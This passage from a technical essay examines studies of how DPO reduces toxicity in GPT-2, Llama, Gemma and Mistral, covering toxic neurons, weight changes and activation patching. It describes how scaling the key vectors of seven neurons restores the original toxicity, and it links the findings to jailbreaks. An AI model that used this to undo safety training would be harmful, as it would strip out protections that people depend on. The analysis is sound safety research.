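A low learning rate and a short run look like the simplest explanation for why the weights changed so little, and training on text close to the model's own output probably helped. The KL term may have contributed, but there is no evidence that it was needed. Training GPT-2 medium at several values of $\beta$ and several learning rates, including a version without a reference model, and comparing the weight changes at equal toxicity would settle the question. This would take little compute by current standards, and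 Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *dpo toxic*, released the models, data and training script needed to do it.

### What barely changed weights can and cannot prove

DPO barely changes the weights, so it can't work by rewriting the toxic value vectors so that they no longer promote toxic words. The cosine similarity alone wouldn't show this. Suppose a value vector has length 3, a swear word's token vector has length 4, and the static score between them is 2. A rotation that leaves the cosine at 0.99 could, in the worst case, lower that score to 0.3. But if each weight can move by at most 0.0017, the score can't fall below about 1.8. The small weight changes therefore give good reason to think that a toxic neuron in the trained GPT-2 would still promote its old words if it fired.

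DPO barely changed any of the model's parameters, so the small change in the toxic vectors doesn't show that it specifically spared them. A run of the same length and learning rate that taught GPT-2 to prefer short sentences, for example, would probably leave those vectors just as intact. Lee and colleagues have no such comparison, and without one, the preservation of the toxic vectors is weak evidence about how DPO treats toxicity in particular.

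Small weight changes can produce a large change in what the model computes. DPO left each vector almost where it was, yet cut toxicity by more than half. Distance in weight space is a poor guide to how deeply behaviour changes, because the effect depends on how the individual weight changes combine. The cosine similarity of 0.99 therefore doesn't show that the safety training is superficial, since it would be much the same whether the change was thorough or flimsy.

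The comparison also doesn't show whether toxicity fell because the toxic neurons fire less. Many other neurons changed their activations in the same run, and in Yang and colleagues' patching experiments, the toxic neurons accounted for only a minor part of the reduction in toxicity.

Intact value vectors fit a bypass well, but they don't rule out erasure in the broader sense. A model could keep a vector that promotes swear words and still lose the earlier processing that detects when an insult is coming. Researchers have to test this by intervening in the trained model and seeing how easily the toxic behaviour comes back, as Lee and colleagues did by scaling up the key vectors of seven toxic neurons.

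## How was the change reversed, and what does the reversal show?

If DPO only keeps the toxic neurons from firing, making them fire again should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues tested this by editing the trained models without further training. In GPT-2 medium, they took the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe and multiplied their key vectors by ten. Toxicity on the challenge prompts rose from 0.208 to 0.458, just above the original model's 0.453. The edit changed 7,168 of the model's roughly 355 million parameters, or 0.002%.

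In Llama 2, each activation is a gate multiplied by a linear factor, so either can be edited. Lee and colleagues first tested setting the gates of eight toxic neurons to 1. In a second test, they left the gates unchanged and tripled the linear factor, apparently in the same neurons. Both edits raised toxicity, but neither brought it near the original level.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 | Share of DPO's reduction undone |
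|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before DPO | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 | |
| GPT-2 after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 | |
| Seven key vectors × 10 | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 | 102% |
| Llama 2 before DPO | 0.359 | 6.10 | 0.227 | |
| Llama 2 after DPO | 0.138 | 6.59 | 0.194 | |
| Eight gates set to 1 | 0.217 | 6.60 | 0.195 | 36% |
| Linear factor × 3 | 0.244 | 6.65 | 0.194 | 48% |

The reversal is therefore complete in GPT-2, judging by the average score, and partial in Llama 2. The percentages depend on the strength of each edit, and Lee and colleagues report only one strength per edit. A different strength might not have matched the original GPT-2 so closely, and a stronger edit might have undone more of the reduction in Llama 2. So 36% and 48% don't measure how much of DPO's effect acts through those neurons.

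Even in GPT-2, the edit didn't return the model to its original state. DPO had raised perplexity from 21.7 to 23.34, and it was still 23.30 after the edit, so DPO's effect on how the model handles ordinary text remained. The toxicity scores are also averages over 1,199 prompts, so two models with the same average can be toxic on different prompts or in different words.

### Why the edit hardly affects ordinary text

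Subtracting a toxic vector from the residual stream raised perplexity, while scaling the keys didn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because only subtraction manipulates the residual stream directly. But a neuron with a larger activation also writes more to the residual stream, so this can't be the whole reason. A more likely reason is that subtraction acts on every token, whereas a scaled neuron matters mainly where it fires. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a neuron for swear words should seldom fire.

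### Does scaling a key vector enlarge its region?

Lee and colleagues explain the result with the activation regions. On their account, scaling up a key vector enlarges its region until the residual stream passes through it again. Their own definition doesn't allow this. With the GeLU, a residual stream $g$ is inside the region of a key vector $k$ when $k \cdot g$ is positive. For any positive factor $c$,

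$$(ck) \cdot g = c\,(k \cdot g)$$

and multiplying a number by $c$ can't change its sign. A vector that was outside the region is still outside it, and the region is exactly as large as before.

In the earlier example, the offset lowered a neuron's input from 2 to −0.5 and its activation from 1.95 to −0.154. Multiplying the key by ten makes the input −5, and the GeLU of −5 is practically zero. The neuron no longer has its slight suppressing effect on toxic words, but it doesn't promote them either, so the edit has not undone the bypass on this token.

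Scaling the key increases the neuron's activation on tokens where it still fires after DPO. If the input is 0.2, the activation is 0.116. The edit raises the input to 2 and the activation to 1.95, about 17 times as much. If the input is already 2, the edit raises the activation from 1.95 to 20, roughly ten times as much.

The definition leaves out bias terms, which GPT-2 has. With a bias $b$, the neuron has a positive activation when $k \cdot g > -b$, and scaling by $c$ changes this condition to $k \cdot g > -b/c$. If $b$ is −1, a factor of ten lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.1, so the region of positive activation grows. If $b$ is +1, the same factor raises the threshold from −1 to −0.1, so the region shrinks. The boundary can't cross $k \cdot g = 0$ in either case, however large the factor. Lee and colleagues don't report the biases of the seven neurons, but anyone could look them up in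 the released model.

On a more charitable reading, scaling the key by ten does enlarge the region. The paper describes the region in words as the place where vectors have high dot products with the key. If "high" means above a fixed threshold, say 15, then any input whose dot product was above 1.5 now qualifies. But this only means that the neuron fires more strongly on those inputs, and it doesn't bring back the residual streams that the offset pushed to the other side of the boundary.

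The success of multiplying the keys by ten suggests that the bypass is only partial, and that the trained GPT-2 still enters the toxic regions on some tokens. If DPO had moved every residual stream out of those regions, the edit would have had almost no effect, unless the biases contributed. The layer-19 plot also fits a partial bypass, since far fewer points activate neuron 770 after DPO but some still do.

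Some residual streams may still re-enter the regions indirectly. The four neurons closest to the probe sit in layers 19, 12, 18 and 13, so stronger activation of the layer 12 neuron changes the input to the other three. Once the model has written a swear word, that word is also part of the context for every later token. Counting the tokens on which each neuron fires before and after the edit would show how much of the effect comes from re-entry and how much from amplification alone, but Lee and colleagues don't give such a count.

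Llama 2 is easier to interpret because its feed-forward layers have no bias terms. Tripling a neuron's linear factor triples its activation for any given input, whether that activation is positive or negative, and leaves its gate unchanged. If DPO had shut the gates completely, the activations would be zero and tripling them would have no effect. Yet this edit restored more toxicity than opening the gates did. DPO seems to have weakened the toxic neurons in Llama 2 without switching them off.

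Setting the gates to 1 is a crude edit because it can weaken a neuron's activation as well as strengthen it. The gate in Llama 2 is a SiLU, a smooth function with no upper limit, so it can be well above 1 on the tokens that matter most. If the gate is 4 on some token and the linear factor is 2, the activation is 8, and fixing the gate at 1 cuts it to 2. If the gate is 0.1 with the same linear factor, the edit raises the activation from 0.2 to 2. Where the linear factor is negative, setting the gate to 1 makes the activation negative, so the neuron pushes the output away from toxic words. The reduced and negative activations could account for part of the shortfall in Llama 2, and that part would be weak evidence about DPO.

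### A sufficient cause is not the mechanism

The result in GPT-2 is good evidence that the toxic value vectors can still promote toxic output after DPO. The small weight changes had already made this likely, but a vector can remain in the weights and lose its influence, for instance if later layers learn to cancel it. Later layers in GPT-2 don't cancel these vectors, at least at the strength used here. If erasure means that nobody can easily recover the behaviour, DPO has not erased toxicity from GPT-2.

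In the experiment, amplifying seven neurons was enough to make the trained GPT-2 as toxic as it was before DPO, as measured by Perspective. Amplifying eight neurons was enough to make the trained Llama 2 more toxic, though still less toxic than before DPO. Neither result is very surprising, since these neurons' value vectors raise the scores of swear words.

The reversal does not confirm that DPO lowered toxicity by keeping these neurons' activity low, though Lee and colleagues also draw that conclusion from it. Increasing the neurons' activity can bring toxicity back even if DPO lowered it in some other way.

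Amplifying the seven toxic neurons could fully restore toxicity even if quieting them was a small part of what DPO did. In a made-up example where toxicity is a simple sum, those neurons contribute 5 units and the rest of the model contributes 40. DPO lowers the seven from 5 to 3 and the rest from 40 to 18, so the total falls from 45 to 21. The seven neurons account for 2 of the 24 units removed, about 8%. Multiplying their remaining contribution by ten raises it from 3 to 30 and brings the total to 48, slightly more than at the start, with the rest of the model still at 18.

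Real toxicity scores don't add up like this, but the totals fall and rise again as the measured scores did, from 0.453 to 0.208 to 0.458. We therefore can't tell from the reversal whether the toxic neurons produced nearly all of DPO's effect or very little of it. Yang and colleagues later measured their share with activation patching and found that it was between 2.5% and 24%, depending on the model.

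*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates that patching part of a model's activations can change its behaviour exactly as intended by switching on a normally dormant pathway. A tenfold increase in seven neurons is a different intervention, but it may likewise produce toxicity through a pathway that the unedited model seldom uses.

A better test would restore the neurons' original activations in the trained model, token by token, and change nothing else. If toxicity then returned to about 0.45, DPO's effect would depend on suppressing those neurons, which would support the bypass account. If it rose only to about 0.25, most of the reduction would have to come from something else.

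### Two missing controls

Lee and colleagues didn't apply the same scaling to the original GPT-2, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether the edit undid DPO or added toxicity on top of it. Suppose the original model scored 0.70 with the same seven keys multiplied by ten. The DPO-trained model would still be about 0.24 less toxic under the same edit, almost the same gap as before, and DPO's protection would be intact despite the added toxicity. If the edited original instead scored 0.46, the same as the edited DPO model, the gap would have closed and "undone" would be the right word.

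The experiment also didn't include scaling seven random neurons for comparison. A tenfold change to any part of a network might disturb it enough to weaken what DPO had taught the model. Scaling random neurons would probably have much less effect than scaling toxic ones, since their value vectors don't favour swear words, but nobody has reported the comparison.

Toxicity can rise through a much wider set of neurons. Yang and colleagues found that DPO increases the toxic contribution of 41% to 48% of neurons, depending on the model. When they patched only these neurons in the original models to their levels after DPO, toxicity rose in all four models. In Gemma-2-2B it rose from 0.488 to 0.686, and perplexity did not worsen. They chose these neurons because they push towards toxicity, so the test isn't a random control. But it does show that the handful of neurons closest to the probe aren't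 the only ones that can make a model more toxic.

### Editing weights and writing prompts

Lee and colleagues present their findings as an explanation of why people can jailbreak aligned models, that is, use a prompt to get forbidden output from them, but they didn't test any jailbreak prompts. Their reversal multiplies key vectors by ten, which requires access to the weights that a chat user doesn't have. A prompt can only change the residual stream, which the edit leaves alone.

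The explanation is still a reasonable hypothesis. If the toxic regions are intact and DPO only bypasses them, an unusual prompt might activate them again. But a prompt could also produce toxic text through neurons unrelated to the seven. Researchers could distinguish these cases by running successful attack prompts on the trained model, checking whether the toxic neurons return to their old activations, and then suppressing those neurons to see whether the attacks still work. Relearning, where someone trains the toxicity back in, needs separate tests.

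The edit is tiny for someone who has the model's weights, but finding the right seven neurons required a probe trained on hundreds of thousands of labeled comments. There is little reason to make the edit in GPT-2 or Llama 2, since the versions without DPO can be downloaded. It would matter more for a model whose developer had released only the safety-trained version.

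## How much of the reduction comes from quieting toxic neurons?

Quieting the toxic neurons explains about a quarter of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium and less in three larger models, according to Yang and colleagues. They published the result in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Andrew Lee, one of the five authors, also led the 2024 study whose account this result corrects.

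### The patching test in four models

Yang and colleagues patched each original model by setting its toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If quieting those neurons were the main cause of the reduction in toxicity, the patched model's output should be nearly as low in toxicity as the DPO model's.

Yang and colleagues chose two sets of neurons. The first contains the 256 neurons whose value vectors are closest to the toxicity probe. That is twice the number Lee and colleagues used, to allow for larger models, though using 128 gave similar results. The second contains only neurons that promote recognisably toxic words. To find these, Yang and colleagues listed the ten tokens nearest to each value vector and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether any were toxic, such as a swear word, a slur or a sexual term.

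| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Neurons with toxic tokens patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Top 256 patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.479 (59 neurons) | 19.7% | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.491 (7 neurons) | 2.0% | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.487 (3 neurons) | 0.4% | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.505 (14 neurons) | 0.6% | 0.455 | 16.5% |

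For the top 256 neurons in GPT-2, the share is

$$\frac{0.545 - 0.465}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.080}{0.335} \approx 23.9\%$$

The scores are averages over 1,199 prompts, so a drop of 0.080 is equivalent to 96 continuations going from a score of 1 to a score of 0. DPO's drop of 0.335 is equivalent to about 400. In Gemma, patching the three neurons with toxic tokens lowers the average by 0.001, or roughly one continuation.

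The smallest shares may not differ from zero. Rounding alone means that Gemma's 0.4% could be anywhere from 0% to 0.8%, and Yang and colleagues give neither error bars nor a comparison with 256 random neurons. The 16.5% share for Mistral's top 256 neurons is also uncertain, because two tables in the paper give different values for the model's toxicity after DPO. With the other value, 0.221, the share would be 18.2%. None of these problems brings the share for any of the four models close to 50%.

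The 2024 account fits best in GPT-2, the model it was mainly about. The 59 neurons with toxic tokens are 0.06% of GPT-2's MLP neurons but produce a fifth of DPO's effect, more than 300 times their proportional share. Lee and colleagues were right that these neurons matter, but there are too few of them, or they do too little, to explain the rest of the reduction.

### Why the figure changed from 31.8% to 4.9% to "2.5% to 24%"

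Earlier versions of the paper gave quite different numbers. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports in its abstract that 31.8% of the toxicity reduction was "due to deactivating toxic neurons". Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) explain in another abstract with the same main title that they got this figure by projecting changes in neuron activations onto the toxicity probe, rather than by switching neurons off and scoring the text.

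The projection measures how much less a neuron writes in the toxic direction after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \big(m_i^{\text{pre}}\, v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{DPO}}\, v_i^{\text{DPO}}\big) \cdot \frac{W_{\text{Toxic}}}{\lVert W_{\text{Toxic}} \rVert}$$

Here $m_i$ is the neuron's activation averaged over all prompts and generated tokens. If a value vector has a component of 2 along the probe and the neuron's average activation falls from 0.10 to 0.04, then $\Delta_i$ is 0.12. The toxic neurons' share is the sum of their $\Delta_i$ divided by the total. This calculation doesn't use a toxicity score.

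By December 2024 the figure had fallen from 31.8% to 4.9%, both in a second workshop paper, *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), and in a revised preprint, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). Both percentages are shares of the projection, so the difference probably comes from a narrower definition of "toxic". The revised preprint counts only neurons that are among the 128 closest to the probe and whose positive activations fell. The earlier figure probably included every neuron that points even slightly towards the probe and became less active, which in GPT-2 would mean thousands of neurons.

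The December revision also reports how changing the neurons themselves affects the toxicity score. Yang and colleagues used the DPO-trained GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues released and scored the text with Perspective API, so the baselines are the same as in the 2024 study.

| Change to the original GPT-2 | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | |
| 128 toxic neurons set to post-DPO averages | 0.404 | 20% |
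| Only the 36 with positive activations set to post-DPO averages | 0.409 | 18% |
| 128 toxic neurons set to zero | 0.409 | 18% |
| Only the 36 with positive activations set to zero | 0.398 | 22% |
| DPO | 0.208 | 100% |

The patching result for GPT-2 changed little between versions, from 20% in December 2024 to 23.9% in the published paper, even though Yang and colleagues had switched to Detoxify as the scorer, doubled the number of neurons and trained their own DPO model. The earlier abstracts gave a share of the projection in a single model, while the published abstract gives the range of patching results across four models, "2.5% to 24%". The figures 31.8%, 4.9% and 24% are therefore not successive estimates of the same quantity.

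The 4.9% and 18% figures describe roughly the same 36 neurons in the same model. They probably differ in part because they use different denominators. The 4.9% appears to be a share of all the reductions in projection, without subtracting the increases in the many neurons whose projection rose. This makes the denominator larger and the share smaller.

Averaging probably matters too, because toxic neurons in GPT-2 fire in spikes, and a share based on average projections underrates such neurons. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 on one token in 30 and zero otherwise, while another stays at 0.1. Both average 0.1, so they count equally in the projection if their value vectors are the same. But if the static score for some swear word is 2, the first neuron multiplies the word's weight by $e^6$, about 400, on the token where it fires, while the second multiplies it by only $e^{0.2}$, about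 1.2, on every token. The first is therefore much more likely to put a swear word into the text. The patching figures better measure how much toxicity these neurons cause.

### Patching with averages

Patching holds each neuron at its average activation whatever the prompt, which in GPT-2 probably makes the toxic neurons look more important than they are. Neuron 770 in layer 19 still fires on some prompts after DPO, but it can't fire at all when fixed at its average, so the patch quiets the toxic neurons more thoroughly than DPO did.

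The results for setting neurons to zero support this, since zero is as far as quieting can go. Setting the 36 toxic neurons with positive activations to zero achieves only 22% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Setting all 128 toxic neurons to zero achieves slightly less, at 18%. Many of the other 92 have small negative activations, so they push weakly against toxic words, and setting them to zero removes that push.

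The argument is weaker for Llama, Gemma and Mistral because activations in their gated layers can be strongly negative, while GPT-2's can barely go below zero. Suppose DPO changes a toxic neuron's activation from 3 to −3 only on tokens where an insult was coming, and leaves it near zero elsewhere. The neuron would then strongly suppress toxicity on those tokens, but its average activation would barely change, so the patch would miss the effect. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility makes the 2.5% and 3.1% for Gemma and Llama less certain than the GPT-2 figure.

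A patch whose activations change with the text would settle the question, and *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one. For each new token, they run the DPO model on the text so far, copy the chosen neurons' activations into the model without DPO, and generate the token from that patched model. They chose about 20,000 neurons by how much their activations differed between the two models, regardless of what the neurons' value vectors promote. These were 3% to 6% of all neurons in versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion parameters.

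On BeaverTails, a set of prompts that test for harmful answers, patching these neurons reproduced 81% to 102% of DPO's improvement, calculated using Yang and colleagues' method. Patching the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The leading neurons promote words unrelated to safety.

Chen and colleagues trained for harmless answers in general, and their training could only rescale the activations of MLP neurons, so their result doesn't measure how much of the toxicity reduction in ordinary DPO comes from quieting toxic neurons. It shows that prompt-specific patching works on long generated answers, and someone could apply the method to Yang and colleagues' 256 neurons.

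### Where to draw the line around "toxic"

The limit of 256 patched neurons is arbitrary, and it is stricter for Llama and Mistral, where it covers only 0.056% of the MLP neurons, than for GPT-2, where it covers 0.26%. Patching the same fraction of Llama as of GPT-2 would require about 1,200 neurons.

Judging neurons by the words they promote is also imprecise. When GPT-2's value vectors are ranked by similarity to the probe, they stop promoting toxic words at around rank 60, and the one at rank 62 promotes "Frenchman", "youngster" and "champ". So about half of the 128 neurons that Lee and colleagues called toxic don't promote obviously toxic words. But one of the three Gemma neurons that passed GPT-4o's test has "ridiculous", "absurd" and "ludicrous" among its top tokens, and these words are not really abusive.

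Yang and colleagues also used the loosest available definition of a toxic neuron. They patched every neuron that had any positive alignment with the probe, had a positive average activation before DPO, and wrote less in the toxic direction afterwards.

| Model | Neurons patched (approximate) | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 4,000 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61,000 | 3.1% |
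| Gemma-2-2B | 36,000 | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 71,000 | 1.6% |

In GPT-2, the share of the reduction that comes from quieting toxic neurons depends heavily on which neurons count as toxic. It is about 20% for neurons that promote toxic words and 41% for all neurons that align with the toxicity probe (48% in the December revision). In Llama and Gemma, quieting accounts for only a small part of the reduction, however broadly toxic neurons are defined.

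In Mistral, oddly, quieting 71,000 neurons has a tenth of the effect of patching 256. Some of those 256 must not be among the 71,000, for example because their activations were already negative before DPO. Pushing such a neuron further below zero makes it suppress toxic words, which is different from quieting it. If these neurons account for most of the 16.5%, that figure overstates the effect of quieting in Mistral.

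### Causes that only work together

A more serious limit is that patching measures only the effect of quieting the toxic neurons on its own. Yang and colleagues generate text with greedy decoding, so a token appears only if it has the highest score. Suppose a swear word scores 3 points above the nearest harmless word. After DPO, the quieter toxic neurons reduce that lead by 2 points and all the other changes reduce it by another 2. Together they remove the swear word, but neither is enough alone. Patching only the toxic neurons would therefore put their share of the reduction at zero, even though DPO would not have removed the word without quieting them.

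The December revision suggests that groups of neurons can have a larger effect together than separately. Patching all the quieted neurons that are positively aligned with the toxicity probe gave 48% of DPO's reduction, and patching another large group gave 18%. Patching both together gave 87%, more than the sum of 66%. The toxic neurons may therefore contribute more once the rest of DPO's changes are in place. One could test this by giving every neuron except the toxic ones its post-DPO activation, then comparing the reduction with that from patching all neurons.

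Other neurons might also take over when the toxic ones are quieted. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looks for neurons behind refusals in models that process images and text. After a first round of patching, it repeats the search to find backup neurons that compensate for those already found. It also compares every candidate with 300 control neurons. Yang and colleagues report neither check for their toxic neurons.

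### The attention layers

The patching experiments cover only MLP neurons, but DPO also trains the attention heads. This doesn't distort the toxic neurons' share, which is a fraction of DPO's full effect, including any contribution from the attention heads. But the rest of the reduction doesn't necessarily come from other MLP neurons.

Attention heads can affect toxicity. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reversed the sign of the output of 8 to 32 selected heads in Mistral, which made the model's text less toxic. Doing the same to random heads left toxicity unchanged or raised it. The experiment didn't involve DPO, so it can't show whether DPO reduces toxicity through those heads.

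Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, mapped how far the attention outputs in each layer of the small version of GPT-2 had moved after DPO, using a sample prompt. The map shows where the model changed, but not how much each change contributed to the drop in toxicity. Measuring that would require patching the attention outputs in the same way as the neurons.

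### What is left of the 2024 account

According to Yang and colleagues, the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues claims that DPO reduces toxicity primarily by dampening toxic neurons, and that weight changes in earlier layers cause this dampening. The word "primarily" comes from Yang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues never estimated how much of the reduction the toxic neurons account for, and they mainly emphasize an offset spread over many value vectors. Yang and colleagues also find small changes across most of the network, so the two studies agree that the effect is widely spread.

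Still, "primarily" is a fair reading. In the 2024 account of GPT-2, the offset lowers toxicity by moving the residual stream out of the regions that trigger toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues describe no other mechanism, and they took the success of reactivating seven neurons as confirmation. In their account, the changes are distributed but all act through the same small set of neurons. The patching test contradicts the second part of that claim.

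The offset could lower toxicity without going through those neurons. Ignoring normalization, an offset $\delta$ that reaches the last layer changes the score of token $w$ by $e_w \cdot \delta$. If $\delta$ points away from swear words, their scores fall even when every toxic neuron fires as before. A distributed offset may therefore be the right explanation for GPT-2, with the toxic neurons as only one of the ways it lowers toxicity.

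Nobody disputes that the toxic value vectors survive DPO, and patching activations can't provide evidence against it. The patching test is also consistent with the finding that the toxic neurons in GPT-2 fire less after DPO, but it was a mistake to infer that toxicity fell mainly for that reason. We don't know whether the same inference is wrong for Llama 2, because Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B instead, and nobody has measured how much of DPO's effect in Llama 2 comes from the toxic neurons that Lee and colleagues describe as "turned off".

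"Bypass" may also be accurate in a broader sense. If toxic text depends on thousands of neurons that each contribute a little, DPO could leave all their weights in place and still change how strongly they fire.

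## Where does the rest of the reduction come from?

Toxic neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small changes in activation across all MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons write less toxicity into the residual stream and the others write more, so the total falls slightly. Their patching tests support a distributed effect, but some of the patterns they report result from how they sorted the neurons.

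### Slightly more than half

Yang and colleagues measure each neuron by its projection change $\Delta_i$, the drop in how much it writes along the toxicity probe. Write $a_i$ for the component of the neuron's value vector along the probe. DPO hardly moves the value vectors, so $a_i$ stays almost the same and

$$\Delta_i \approx \big(m_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{DPO}}\big)\, a_i$$

where both activations are averages over prompts and tokens. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron writes less toxicity after DPO, and a negative one means that it writes more. (An appendix table in the paper has the signs the other way round, but the percentages are the same.)

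The projection change is positive for 58.5% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 53.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, 52.0% in Mistral-7B and 51.8% in Gemma-2-2B. If 52 out of 100 neurons each write one unit less and the other 48 each write one unit more, the net reduction is only 4 units, although the individual changes total 100 units.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a balancing act in which DPO redistributes toxicity across the network. A simpler reading is that most of the changes are unrelated to toxicity. If DPO had changed every activation at random, about half of the neurons would write less toxicity and half would write more. Only the excess over one half needs an explanation, and the percentages don't measure how much it reduces toxicity, because a neuron that barely changes counts as much as one that changes a lot.

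The net reduction is negligible in roughly the first ten layers and tends to grow after that, though less clearly in Gemma. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this trend may be partly an artefact of training the probe on the last layer. Earlier layers may represent toxicity along other directions. The projection also misses indirect effects. For example, a neuron in layer 3 that helps later layers detect an insult could matter a great deal and still have a $\Delta_i$ near zero.

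The text may also affect the averages. Each model's activations apparently come from its own continuations, and the DPO-trained model writes fewer swear words. Many neurons would have different averages on cleaner text even if DPO had not changed them or their inputs. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of safety neurons by comparing the two models' activations on the same text.

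### The four neuron groups

Yang and colleagues set aside the neurons that write more toxicity after DPO. They sort the rest into four groups by whether a neuron's value vector points towards the probe (toxic-aligned) or away from it (anti-toxic), and whether its average activation before DPO was positive or negative. This table uses invented numbers to show how a neuron in each group can write less toxicity.

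| Group | Value vector | $a_i$ | Activation before DPO | Activation after DPO | $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Toxic-aligned | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| TN | Toxic-aligned | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.09 | +0.02 |
| AP | Anti-toxic | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| AN | Anti-toxic | −0.5 | −0.09 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

The TP neuron is the familiar case, a toxic-aligned neuron whose activation falls after DPO. The TN neuron's negative activation reverses its value vector, so it already pushes slightly away from toxicity before DPO and pushes harder afterward. The AP neuron writes more of an anti-toxic vector after DPO.

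An AN neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, but its activation is negative, so the neuron pushes towards toxicity. DPO reduces this push. To show which words such neurons promote, Yang and colleagues reverse the sign of several anti-toxic value vectors and project them onto the vocabulary. Many of the reversed vectors promote swear words, while one from layer 15 of GPT-2 promotes milder words, such as "harmful", "worse" and "unfavorable".

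The groups divide the toxicity-reducing neurons very differently in the two models:

| Group | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| TN | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| AP | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| AN | 50.9% | 25.5% |
| Neurons in all four groups | 57,501 | 239,460 |

These figures are shares of neurons, not of the toxicity reduction, and they mostly reflect the models' state before DPO. Half of Llama's neurons have negative activations on average. If value vectors point towards or away from the probe equally often, random changes would put 25% of the neurons in each group, which almost exactly matches the result. In GPT-2, where 87% of neurons have negative activations, random changes would put about 44% of neurons in each of TN and AN, and 6% in each of TP and AP. The actual figures differ mainly in having more AN neurons and fewer TN and AP neurons.

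Yang and colleagues also report that activations fall in the toxic-aligned groups and rise in the anti-toxic ones, in all four models. They would have found this pattern whatever DPO did, because they kept only neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$. If the value vector doesn't move, $\Delta_i$ can be positive for a toxic-aligned neuron only if its activation falls, and for an anti-toxic neuron only if its activation rises. The neurons they set aside must show the opposite pattern for the same reason.

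### Patching all four groups

The patching test is stronger evidence because it could have failed. In the original model, Yang and colleagues fixed one group of neurons at their average activations after DPO, then added the other groups one at a time.

| Model | Before DPO | TP patched | AN added | TN added | AP added (all four) | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.407 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
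| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.391 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.502 | 0.307 | 0.238 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups achieves 121% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and 117% in Mistral, but only 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. The drop the table shows for each group can depend on the order of patching. In Llama, the AP group brings the largest drop, but it was patched last and might have done much less if patched first.

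The patch can beat DPO because it copies the changes that lower the projection and leaves out the ones that raise it. In the example of 100 neurons, this would give a reduction of 52 units, compared with 4 for DPO. If toxicity scores simply followed the total projection, the patch should have beaten DPO by a wide margin in every model, but it did worse than DPO in Llama and Gemma.

The shortfall could have several causes. The patch leaves out DPO's changes to the attention heads and value vectors, and it fixes each patched neuron at its average activation, so those neurons can't respond to the text. The total projection may also be a poor measure of how toxic the output will be. Patching every MLP neuron, including those that write more toxicity, would help distinguish between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report that test.

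The patch also makes the text worse as measured by F1, the overlap with real continuations of Wikipedia sentences. F1 falls from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2, from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama and from 0.231 to 0.213 in Gemma. In Mistral it falls to 0.209 from either 0.221 or 0.231, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. DPO itself leaves F1 almost unchanged. Holding half of the network constant could make the text blander or less coherent, and some of the drop in toxicity may come from that.

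The reverse experiment is the best evidence against that worry. Patching only the neurons that write more toxicity also holds about half of the neurons constant, but toxicity rose in Gemma, Llama (to 0.536), Mistral (0.611) and GPT-2 (0.853). The GPT-2 figure is hard to interpret because log perplexity almost doubled, from 3.08 to 6.05, but perplexity hardly changed in Gemma and Mistral. The sign of the projection change therefore predicts whether a large set of neurons will raise or lower toxicity, and general damage can't explain both results.

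None of this shows that DPO needs half of the network. Chen and colleagues point out that patching a large enough share of neurons always restores the trained behaviour, so they looked for a small set that would do the same. Patching the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most, about 5% of the total, was enough. The later version of their paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps that figure. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) treats it as established that less than 1% of a model's parameters is enough to suppress harmful content.

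These sparse accounts concern safety in general, and Chen and colleagues used a restricted form of DPO, so they don't directly contradict the toxicity results. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as sparse, since 20,000 neurons is a small set compared with 350,000 but a large one compared with the 256 toxic neurons that Yang and colleagues tested. Their experiments went from a few hundred neurons chosen by alignment to groups of tens of thousands, but they never ranked neurons by their change to find the smallest set that reproduces DPO's reduction. That set might be a few percent of the network.

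### Do the changes depend on how toxic a neuron is?

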